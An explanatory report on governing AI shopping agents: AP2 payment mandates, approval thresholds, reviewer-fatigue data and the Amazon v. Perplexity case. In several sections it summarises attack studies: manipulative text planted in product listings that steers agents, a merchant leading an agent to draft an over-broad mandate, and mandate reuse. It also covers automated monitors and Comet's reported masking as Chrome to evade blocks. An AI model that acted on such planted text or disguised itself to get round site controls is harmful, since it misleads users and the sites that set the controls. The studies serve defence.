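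A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and it goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money, and it goes to the credential provider and the others who handle the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one approves a specific purchase. A user who is present can simply approve the closed mandates. For a user who will be away, the documentation gives the example of a pair of limited-edition shoes:

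1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of the shoes from a named merchant, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 payable to that merchant.
2. The trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan and so signs them. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it: one pair of shoes for $199.
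4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for $199. Both contain the same digest of the merchant's description, so neither will work for a different basket.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that the shoes and its own name match the user's conditions and that the basket hasn't changed. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
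7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence.

If the merchant had asked for $201, the credential provider should have refused to issue the token. The firm's $620 order would fail at the same step, before the seller could collect any money.

The division of work also reduces the risk that a seller will learn the firm's limit and charge up to it. Under AP2, the price limit is in the payment mandate, which the seller doesn't need to check unless it acts as its own payment processor. But if the credential provider fails to enforce the limit, the seller could argue, as it could with any private limit, that it never saw it.

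Under AP2, the user can sign mandates with their own digital credential, or the agent's provider can sign them after obtaining the user's consent. The second method is simpler, but every merchant then has to decide which providers to trust.

In version 0.1 of AP2, an intent mandate recorded what the user wanted and a cart mandate recorded the final basket. Many descriptions of the protocol still use these older names. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where two working groups continue to develop it.

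### What AP2's limits can express

The documentation defines ten types of constraint for open mandates. Merchants check the first two, and the payment side checks the rest.

| Constraint | What it limits | How the firm could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may shop | The listed sellers |
| Line items | Products and quantities | A specific basket |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | The listed sellers |
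| Amount range | The size of each payment | Up to $500 |
| Budget | The total of repeated payments | $2,000 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | Whenever supplies run low |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account the agent may use | The company card |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Which companies may start a bank payment | Not needed for a card |
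| Execution date | When the payment may take place | The current month |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to | The mandate for office supplies |

Most of the firm's grant fits, but the budget constraint adds up everything the agent has spent under one mandate and doesn't reset, so the owner would have to sign a new mandate each month to set a monthly limit. The documentation also defines the amount range in cents but gives an example that appears to be in dollars. If a developer wrote $500 as 50,000 cents and the wallet read the number as dollars, the agent could place orders of up to $50,000.

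The line-items constraint can't express a category like "office supplies" because it lists product codes and quantities that the basket has to match exactly. It can include alternatives, such as red or blue shoes, so the firm could name two acceptable brands of toner. That would block the unwanted substitute, but it would also block a suitable third brand when the other two were out of stock. The constraint describes one complete basket, so it suits a planned order better than a month of assorted purchases.

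None of the ten constraints covers delivery speed or the price of a single item. The firm could name its usual toner and still pay for overnight delivery, or name a type of paper and be overcharged for it. AP2 lets developers add constraint types if they specify the data and the exact method of checking. Delivery speed would be a reasonable addition, because the merchant's description in the shoe example already includes "Standard Shipping". A rule such as "Don't pay for speed unless we're nearly out" would be much harder to add, since the merchant doesn't know how much toner the firm has.

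The merchant also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to make the sale and it decides whether the items meet the user's conditions. The payment side has no such conflict, but it checks only the money. A merchant that ignored the item limits could probably complete the sale, although the signed mandate would help the firm prove later that the limits were ignored.

Simultaneous orders are also a problem for AP2's budget. The payment side adds each purchase to the running total after approving it, and the documentation doesn't require it to reserve the money first. Instead, AP2 forbids the shopping agent to sign a mandate that overlaps an earlier one until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. This places the main duty on software that AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The payment side may reject overlapping mandates but doesn't have to. As a partial solution, the documentation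 suggests keeping the agent's signing key in ordinary code that inspects each mandate before signing it. A wallet that reserved each amount would be safer for the firm.

AP2 does not yet cover attenuation. The specification states that one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, but the current version leaves this out.

### When a check can't decide

If a merchant or credential provider doesn't recognize a constraint in the mandate, or can't tell whether a purchase meets it, it returns an "unresolved constraint" error. The agent can then bring the user back to the trusted surface to approve the closed mandates in person. A merchant can also require this approval when the user hasn't asked for a specific product.

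Suppose an owner limits an agent to "office supplies" and the agent tries to buy a desk lamp. A seller that can't classify the lamp can return an error that leaves the decision to the owner. An order that plainly breaks a limit gets a different error, which ends the attempt. AP2 can therefore approve an order, refuse it, or ask the owner. Asking is useful only if the people who program the checks use it sparingly, because an owner who has to approve every purchase gains little from having an agent.

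It also depends on a check that detects when something is unclear. If the firm had limited only sellers and amounts, the $480 toner order would not trigger this error, because it clearly satisfies both limits.

### Visa's controls for ChatGPT

In June 2026, according to Axios, Visa and OpenAI were planning spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. AP2 has close equivalents of all three, and the main difference is where the checks would take place.

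A card network can apply a cap at any shop that accepts the card, including shops that don't support mandates. But it usually receives the merchant and the total, not the individual products. It could stop the $620 order and an order from an unlisted seller, but it couldn't distinguish $480 of toner from a $480 tablet. AP2 can check the products, but only if both the merchant and the credential provider have adopted it.

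The firm doesn't have to choose, since AP2 also allows card networks to check payment mandates. Visa also has a Trusted Agent Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues describe as a way to authenticate agents to merchants. It helps a seller identify the agent at checkout, which is separate from limiting what that agent may spend.

### What valid signatures miss

Mandates are good at limiting the size of a mistake. The AP2 documentation says that a misled agent may choose a bad product, but that the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". If the budget check works, the firm can lose at most $500 on one order and $2,000 in a month, though the agent may still buy the wrong toner.

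In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested how easily someone could influence an agent's choice. They built a shopping agent on version 0.1 of AP2, using Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten normal trials, it recommended suitable products. When they planted manipulative text in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly went against the user's requirements. In a separate test, a hostile user obtained another customer's stored data in two of ten trials. AP2's mandates remained valid throughout both tests.

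The test was small, and current models may be harder to fool. It also used the version of AP2 in which the user approves the basket, so it measured bad recommendations rather than lost money. An absent user couldn't reject a bad recommendation. A mandate that named particular shoes would have prevented the switch, but people often use a shopping agent because they don't yet know which shoes they want.

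A more serious failure affects the limits themselves, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on version 0.2 with a user who wanted a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant supplied misleading terms, and a weakened internal check failed to flag a problem. The agent drafted a mandate that allowed up to $80 and did not restrict who could receive the money. The screen showed both facts but presented them as allowances for the checkout, and the user approved. The merchant then charged $80, which was within the signed limit, and every signature was valid.

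Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and warn the user when a restriction is missing. They also want ordinary code to compare the draft with the user's original request and reject a higher limit. This comparison would work well when the request includes a number, such as $50, but would help less when the user asked for "a reasonable price".

Another weakness is that the seller check can pass a merchant the firm may never have meant to approve. If a marketplace is on the firm's list, AP2 may receive only the marketplace's name, even when an outside merchant chose the terms and ships the goods.

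Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of setup. Each threat's score is the average of a standard severity score and a score for the risks that AI agents add, both out of 10. This average is then multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks have worked in tests but not yet in real use. Manipulating what an agent reads before it drafts a mandate scored (8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97, or about 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7. Eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating.

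These scores assume that nobody has installed defenses. Aviv and colleagues also built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 existed. The results show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a real wallet or shop. Most of the eight high-risk threats exploit the systems around the mandates, such as shared tools, directories of agents, and payment platforms that fail to keep their customers' data separate.

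A genuine mandate can also be used with the wrong merchant or more than once. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a study done at eBay before version 0.2 came out, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attempts to reuse a mandate with the same merchant and to redirect it to a different one. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of these attempts. The researchers then added a check that ties each mandate to a particular task, agent, merchant and type of action, so a mandate for one merchant fails at another. They also gave each mandate a number that works only once, so a second charge fails. Together, the two checks stopped every attempt and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

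The first system had no check that could have caught these attempts, which makes the jump from 0 to 100 percent less impressive. The speed is the more useful result, because it suggests that delay is no reason to leave the checks out. Version 0.2 of AP2 now ties each mandate to a single checkout and to the agent's key. Aviv and colleagues still list reuse as a medium risk, scoring it 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the same authorization at once.

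Aviv and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for such weaknesses in an AP2 system. On their own test system, it found 14 of the 18 weaknesses they had planted. The four it missed all involved misleading an agent, although it caught some others of that kind. A firm could use such a program to find a missing limit or a badly protected key, but it would be less reliable at finding ways a seller's page might mislead the agent into making the wrong purchase.

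## Which decisions should go back to a person?

An order can pass every software check and still be wrong, as the $480 toner order was. A person might spot the mistake, so a permission can have a middle level between allowing an action and forbidding it, where the agent prepares the order and a person approves or rejects it. AP2 falls back on this level when a check is inconclusive, and ChatGPT Wallet uses it for every purchase. The small firm's owner could ask to see every order too, but each one takes time, and people who get many requests tend to stop reading them.

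### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of reviewing it. If the reviewer would catch every mistake, asking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose 2 percent of the agent's orders are wrong, and a review takes three minutes of the owner's time, worth $3. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $3 ÷ 0.02, or $150. Reviewers miss some mistakes, so this threshold has to be divided by the share they catch. If the owner catches half, it doubles to $300.

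Whether a purchase is worth reviewing depends on the possible loss, which can be much smaller than the price. If the seller takes back the wrong toner for $15 in postage, a mistaken $480 order loses only about $15, and a $3 review is a waste. A five-year copier lease at $90 a month commits the firm to $5,400. With a 2% chance of a mistake, reviewing the lease is worthwhile even if the owner catches only one mistake in 20, because the review saves an average of $5.40 (0.02 × 0.05 × $5,400) and costs $3.

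The chance of error also varies. If 10 percent of orders from new sellers are wrong but only 0.2 percent of repeat paper orders are, a reviewer who catches every error should check new-seller orders above $30 and repeat paper orders above $1,500.

The formula leaves out good orders that the owner rejects by mistake and the cost of running out of toner while a request waits, but it shows why reviewing everything is a poor use of time. Suppose the firm spends its monthly $2,000 on three orders of $400 and 20 orders of $40, and a wrong order wastes its full price. If the owner catches half the mistakes, reviewing the three large orders costs $9 and saves $12 on average. Reviewing all 23 costs $69 and saves an average of $20, or less if the extra requests make the owner careless.

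### Levels set by stakes, reversibility and record

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which an agent's permissions depend on the task and the agent's record. For routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could hold a standing permission. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, and sometimes a person would have to approve first. Agents that have earned little trust would face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while those with strong records would work with little intervention.

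The three Google DeepMind researchers separate reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public record, and trust is the threshold each principal sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent record of buying paper could still fall short of the firm's threshold for signing a lease. The framework is conceptual, so it gives no dollar amounts or error rates at which the level should change.

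The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, offers more practical advice. It suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, actions that are unusual for the agent, and any others the user chooses. It lists making payments as irreversible, which would send every order back to the owner, but it also suggests letting users require approval only for purchases above a certain amount. The second approach suits office supplies better, since the firm can return most of them.

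The category of unusual actions is the most useful for the toner dispute. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The firm could similarly ask to see any order with an unfamiliar brand or a delivery charge more than twice the usual one, which would have caught the overnight toner order.

One case in the framework is Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its system for internal computer-support requests with an AI agent. To turn these ideas into levels, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

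| Level | Share of Dayos's requests | Example at Dayos | What the firm could put here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without an engineer | 60% | Password resets | Repeat orders of returnable paper |
| The agent proposes and an engineer approves | 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | New sellers, substitutes, large orders |
| The agent may not act | 10% | Security changes | Leases, transfers to strangers |

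Even at the top level, the person who asked for help confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer checks a sample of cases every two weeks. The reviews come too late to stop a mistake, but Dayos allows this only for actions it can reverse. The case study reports that the arrangement saves $121,000 a year in license fees. It doesn't report an error rate, so it is better evidence that the arrangement is workable than that Dayos assigned decisions to the right levels.

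### Evidence for widening or narrowing a permission

An agent's success with one kind of purchase is weak evidence that it will handle another kind well. Jonny Holmström makes this point about customer billing in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026). An agent that drafts good replies about unpaid invoices may be able to waive a fee from the same screen, but the two tasks need different judgment. He describes three levels of authority, in which the agent advises, acts when specified conditions hold, or completes a class of routine actions without prior approval. Each move up should be a new decision with its own evidence, because otherwise a company can hand over authority just by adding a "send" button.

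An owner might need to see about 150 orders in a row without a mistake to be fairly confident that the agent's error rate is below 2 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of 149 correct orders in a row would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5 percent. At 23 orders a month, reaching 150 takes more than six months. Someone also has to check those orders properly, because an unnoticed mistake would be counted as a success.

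The record should cover the kind of order the owner wants to relax the rules for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A provider could pool results from thousands of customers and reach 150 orders in minutes, but those customers might buy different things from different sellers.

Narrowing a permission takes much less evidence. If the error rate were 2 percent, three or more wrong orders out of 20 would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so an owner who sees this should stop assuming 2 percent. A single bad purchase may also justify narrowing the permission if it exposed a cause that will recur, such as planted text on a listed seller's page. Tomašev and colleagues would automate part of this by canceling an agent's credentials as soon as its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behavior.

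Some changes should prompt a review even when nothing has gone wrong. Holmström lists a new model, revised instructions, a changed company policy and a new connection to another system. This is awkward for a small firm, because the provider may replace the model before the firm has collected 150 orders. Returning to full approval after every update would make the earlier record useless. Checking the larger orders more closely for a few weeks would take less work and would probably catch a serious deterioration.

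### What people do when software asks

The best measurements of how people approve agents' actions come from programming rather than shopping. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

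Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93 percent. By mid-2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

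A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 2 percent of orders were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 98 percent. The same problem affects IMDA's advice to watch how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean either an inattentive reviewer or a good agent. The framework also suggests tracking how long reviewers take. Approving a $400 order in one second is stronger evidence of carelessness, though a long pause could just mean that the owner was on the phone.

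A better test is to slip in a request that a careful person would reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

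These rates greatly change the review calculation. The table keeps the 2 percent error rate and the $3 review.

| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Loss above which a review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | $150 |
| 50% | $300 |
| 13.6% | $1,103 |
| 5% | $3,000 |

If the owner were as inattentive as the average tester, no order within the $500 limit would be worth reviewing, but the owner would probably do better. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and an order for "toner, $480, overnight delivery" is easier to judge than a shell command. A firm that places 23 orders a month will never face 50 requests in one sitting. The decline within a session is still a good reason to keep requests few, and a firm could test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a fake bad order that no seller receives.

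### Formal and real authority

Someone who approves everything may control little, as the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. If the manager learns enough, she chooses for herself; otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because it is likely to be better than a blind choice or no project. If the manager becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate effectively decides (1 − E) × e of cases. An AI agent nearly always has a proposal, so e is close to 1. If the owner really examines one order in 20, E is 0.05, and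 the agent effectively decides about 95 percent of orders even though the owner approves every one.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a manager may gain by staying too busy to interfere, because overruling people too often discourages them from looking for good projects. That benefit probably doesn't carry over to software, which should search for toner just as thoroughly after ten rejections. The main reason to leave real authority with a software agent is then to save the owner's time.

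Additional approval screens return real authority to the owner only if they also supply information. If the agent writes the request, it also chooses which facts the owner sees. The last price paid for toner and the current stock, taken from the firm's own records, would give the owner an independent basis for saying no. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason from the reviewer for high-risk actions. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want approval to require more effort when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and little effort otherwise. They warn against keeping a person in the process merely to take the blame for outcomes the person can't control.

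### A payment system with three levels

The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) builds approval into software for agents that pay with cryptocurrency. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes eight checks that run before each payment. They cover the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the method of payment, whether this is the agent's first payment under the rules, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

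A payment that passes all eight checks goes through automatically. Otherwise the owner gets a request to approve, reject or modify the payment, which expires after 30 minutes by default. Changes to the rules, such as raising a spending limit or clearing the list of approved recipients, get the strictest treatment and require verification such as a face or fingerprint scan. This is sensible because a bad limit affects every later order, not just one payment.

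Wang's targets are for these checks to automatically block at least 90 percent of unauthorized transactions and to block or send for review at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. The code has 208 automated tests, but Wang has not reported results for either target.

Meeting both targets could still leave the owner with many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are unauthorized. The checks would stop 18 of those and up to 49 of the 980 legitimate orders. If every stopped order went to the owner, as many as 49 of the 67 requests, or 73 percent, would be for legitimate orders. An owner who learns that most alarms are false will be more inclined to approve the next request.

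The design's algorithm sends every payment that fails a check to the owner for review, and blocks payments outright only when the owner has frozen the agent. It is therefore hard to see how the full system could meet the target of automatically blocking 90 percent, unless Wang counts requests that expire without an answer. The target fits better with a simpler version, included for comparison, that drops failed payments without asking anyone.

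The planned experiment would also be an easy test. About 950 of its 1,000 unauthorized requests break at least one rule that the checks enforce, and all 500 legitimate requests comply with them all. A good score would show that the code works, but not that it can recognize an unwanted purchase. The other 50 or so requests come closer to testing this, because each passes every check and only the pattern looks wrong, as when a rapid series of payments uses up the day's budget.

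Wang acknowledges that an attacker could wear the owner down with requests, for example by sending 50 in 30 minutes. AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests or group them. Until it does, the owner's best defense is to freeze the agent, which also rejects everything in the queue.

### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

Some people who design controls support Wagman's complaint that an agent needing approval is only a faster checkout button. Wang writes that having a human approve every call "defeats the purpose of delegation". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

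New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is above 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Watching an agent and intervening when needed works less well for purchases than for programming, because an agent can place an order in seconds. A programmer can stop a long job halfway, test the code and undo the changes. The firm could give the owner time to intervene by having the agent hold small orders until 5 p.m. and then send any that the owner hasn't canceled. The owner wouldn't have to do anything about good orders, but a bad one would go out on any day the owner forgot to check. If an order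 is expensive or irreversible, the agent should not place it without the owner's approval, as IMDA recommends when a human supervisor can't be reached.

The objection is also weaker when the agent has already done more work. A person who spends three minutes approving a $40 box of pens may have been able to buy it in the same time. If the agent has compared 30 printers, a three-minute approval takes up a small part of the time the agent saved.

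Owners can also approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, because some may have changed their minds about what they wanted. The firm's agent could send the owner a shopping list to edit on the first of each month, and ask again only if it needed to depart from the list.

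The agent can help identify which decisions should go back to a person by recognizing when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. It may still ask at the wrong moments.

Another option is to have separate software do most of the reviews. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check. In the experiment with the paid testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The experiment didn't measure how many safe commands the check would have blocked, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

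An automated reviewer also needs to know what the owner wants. Deleting a company's database is dangerous in almost any office, but whether it is a mistake to order toner for overnight delivery depends on the firm. The reviewer would still have to ask about any preference the owner never wrote down. Even for coding, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

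## What if the user permits the agent and the website forbids it?

A seller may refuse to deal with the firm's software even if the owner approves every order. An agent that shops on a website needs consent from both the firm, which decides what its agent may do, and the business that runs the website, which decides what software may do there. An agent with only its user's consent is also partly authorized, but the owner can't fix that by changing a setting.

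A website can also give partial consent. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. If Amazon is on the small firm's list of sellers, an agent that follows the firm's rules and Amazon's can compare paper prices there but can't log in and place an order, even though the firm has allowed it to do both.

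### How Comet shopped on Amazon

The main American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, four things happen:

1. The browser loads a page from Amazon, often while the user is logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot or copies the page's code, and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
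3. The servers work out what to do next and send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, for example by clicking a button, and the browser sends the request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore guide the shopping but exchange no data with Amazon's. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

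About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. It complained that agents made shopping and customer service worse, and that Comet hid what it was. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleged Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, which made the agent look like a person using Chrome.

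Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity held that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On that view, Amazon had no more right to refuse the Assistant than to refuse the customer. Amazon sued in November 2025. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon called Comet's conduct a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick".

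### The injunction of March 9, 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or went beyond its authorization, and that in doing so it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

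Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, found that Amazon would probably win and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required the company to delete the customer data its agents had collected there.

Her decision relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which users had voluntarily given another company their Facebook passwords. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke that company's access. By the same reasoning, a customer's permission to the Assistant didn't help Perplexity once Amazon had refused access.

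The injunction never took effect because court orders suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Articles from those months can now mislead readers because Chesney's ruling no longer stands. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, for example, describes how the ruling extended the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents.

### Why the user "accessed" Amazon

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated (canceled) the injunction. They first interpreted "access" to mean entering a computer system. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how they ruled out each way Perplexity might have entered Amazon's.

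Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so Perplexity's own computers had not accessed Amazon's. Perplexity had not used the Assistant to gain access either, because the judges saw the user as the one using it. The Assistant itself could not be the violator, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. However advanced the Assistant was, the court considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

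The screenshots mattered because they traveled through the user's machine. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with the website's servers.

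Any remaining doubt favored Perplexity because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws against liability. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The California statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it too concerns the person who gains or causes access.

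The route the data takes is an odd test of who is responsible for a purchase. If Perplexity ran the same browser in a data center instead of on the customer's computer, the customer might notice no difference, and Perplexity would have as much influence over the purchase. The test makes more sense for an anti-hacking law, which is about breaking into computers rather than who chose what to buy.

The judges didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization, because it had not accessed Amazon's computers. They left open whether a customer's consent is enough when the website refuses, a question Chesney had answered.

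They also found that Amazon had not shown a strong need for an injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that they considered its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its other evidence weak and abstract. That evidence included the claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

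### What Amazon can still do

The decision assessed Amazon's chances under two statutes and was not a final judgment. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not rule out a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its provider's servers contact the website directly.

Both exceptions could matter to the small firm. An owner who sits at a computer and asks an agent to buy paper is much like Comet's users. An agent that reorders paper every month unsupervised has more autonomy. If it also browses from a virtual computer that its provider runs, as OpenAI's Dots probably do, the provider's machines may contact the seller directly.

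Amazon may also have claims in contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, the court said the decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray point to LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied data from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's argument under the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

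A contract claim against Perplexity may be harder, because it was Amazon's customers who accepted the terms in order to shop. Amazon might have to show that Perplexity also accepted them, or argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break them. Customers are the easier target. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users under the computer-access statutes or on other grounds.

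A firm that logs in to its own account would have a good defense to a hacking claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, not by using permitted parts for an improper purpose. But the firm could still be breaching Amazon's terms. Over a few boxes of paper, Amazon is more likely to close the account than to sue. Despite the breach, the firm might still have to pay for an order that Amazon had accepted, because the law generally attributes the order to the firm.

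### After the ruling

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reports. The court refused on September 10.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something "its own servers contradicted". If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's computers did contact Amazon's directly, the August decision will lose its main factual basis.

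Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law in both disputes. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

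The August decision gave neither Perplexity nor its users a right to be served. Amazon can still turn away the small firm's agent, whatever the firm has permitted, if Amazon's software can recognize it.

### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a limited right for users to send an agent. If someone may do something in an online account by hand, they ask, may she choose software to do it for her? Their "delegation right" has four conditions:

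- It is revocable, so the user can end the agent's access.
- It is identity-preserving, so the agent acts as the user's representative and doesn't become a new account holder.
- It is limited in scope, so the agent can do no more than the user's account allows.
- It is specific in mode, so it covers only how the user exercises existing rights and adds no new ones.

The third condition is separate from the firm's own limits. If the firm's account with a seller doesn't allow purchases on credit, its agent can't buy on credit even if the owner wants it to. The right also wouldn't cover agents that evade security checks, ignore limits on how often they may send requests, or expose other people's data.

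The economic argument is that a firm and its provider will invest less in an agent, or not at all, if they expect website owners to demand a share of the benefit later. The firm has to spend money setting up the agent and telling it what to buy, and the provider has to spend money making it work reliably on each website. Once they have spent this money, a website's owner can threaten to block the agent unless they hand over a share, which economists call a hold-up.

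Suppose an agent for one website would produce $900 in benefits and cost the firm and the provider a combined $700 to set up. Zhang and Xu divide benefits by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the parties could join. If the agent is worthless unless the firm, the provider and the website all take part, each gets a third. The firm and the provider would together receive $600, less than their $700 cost, so they wouldn't build it. With a protected right of access, they would keep the whole $900 and gain $200 after costs.

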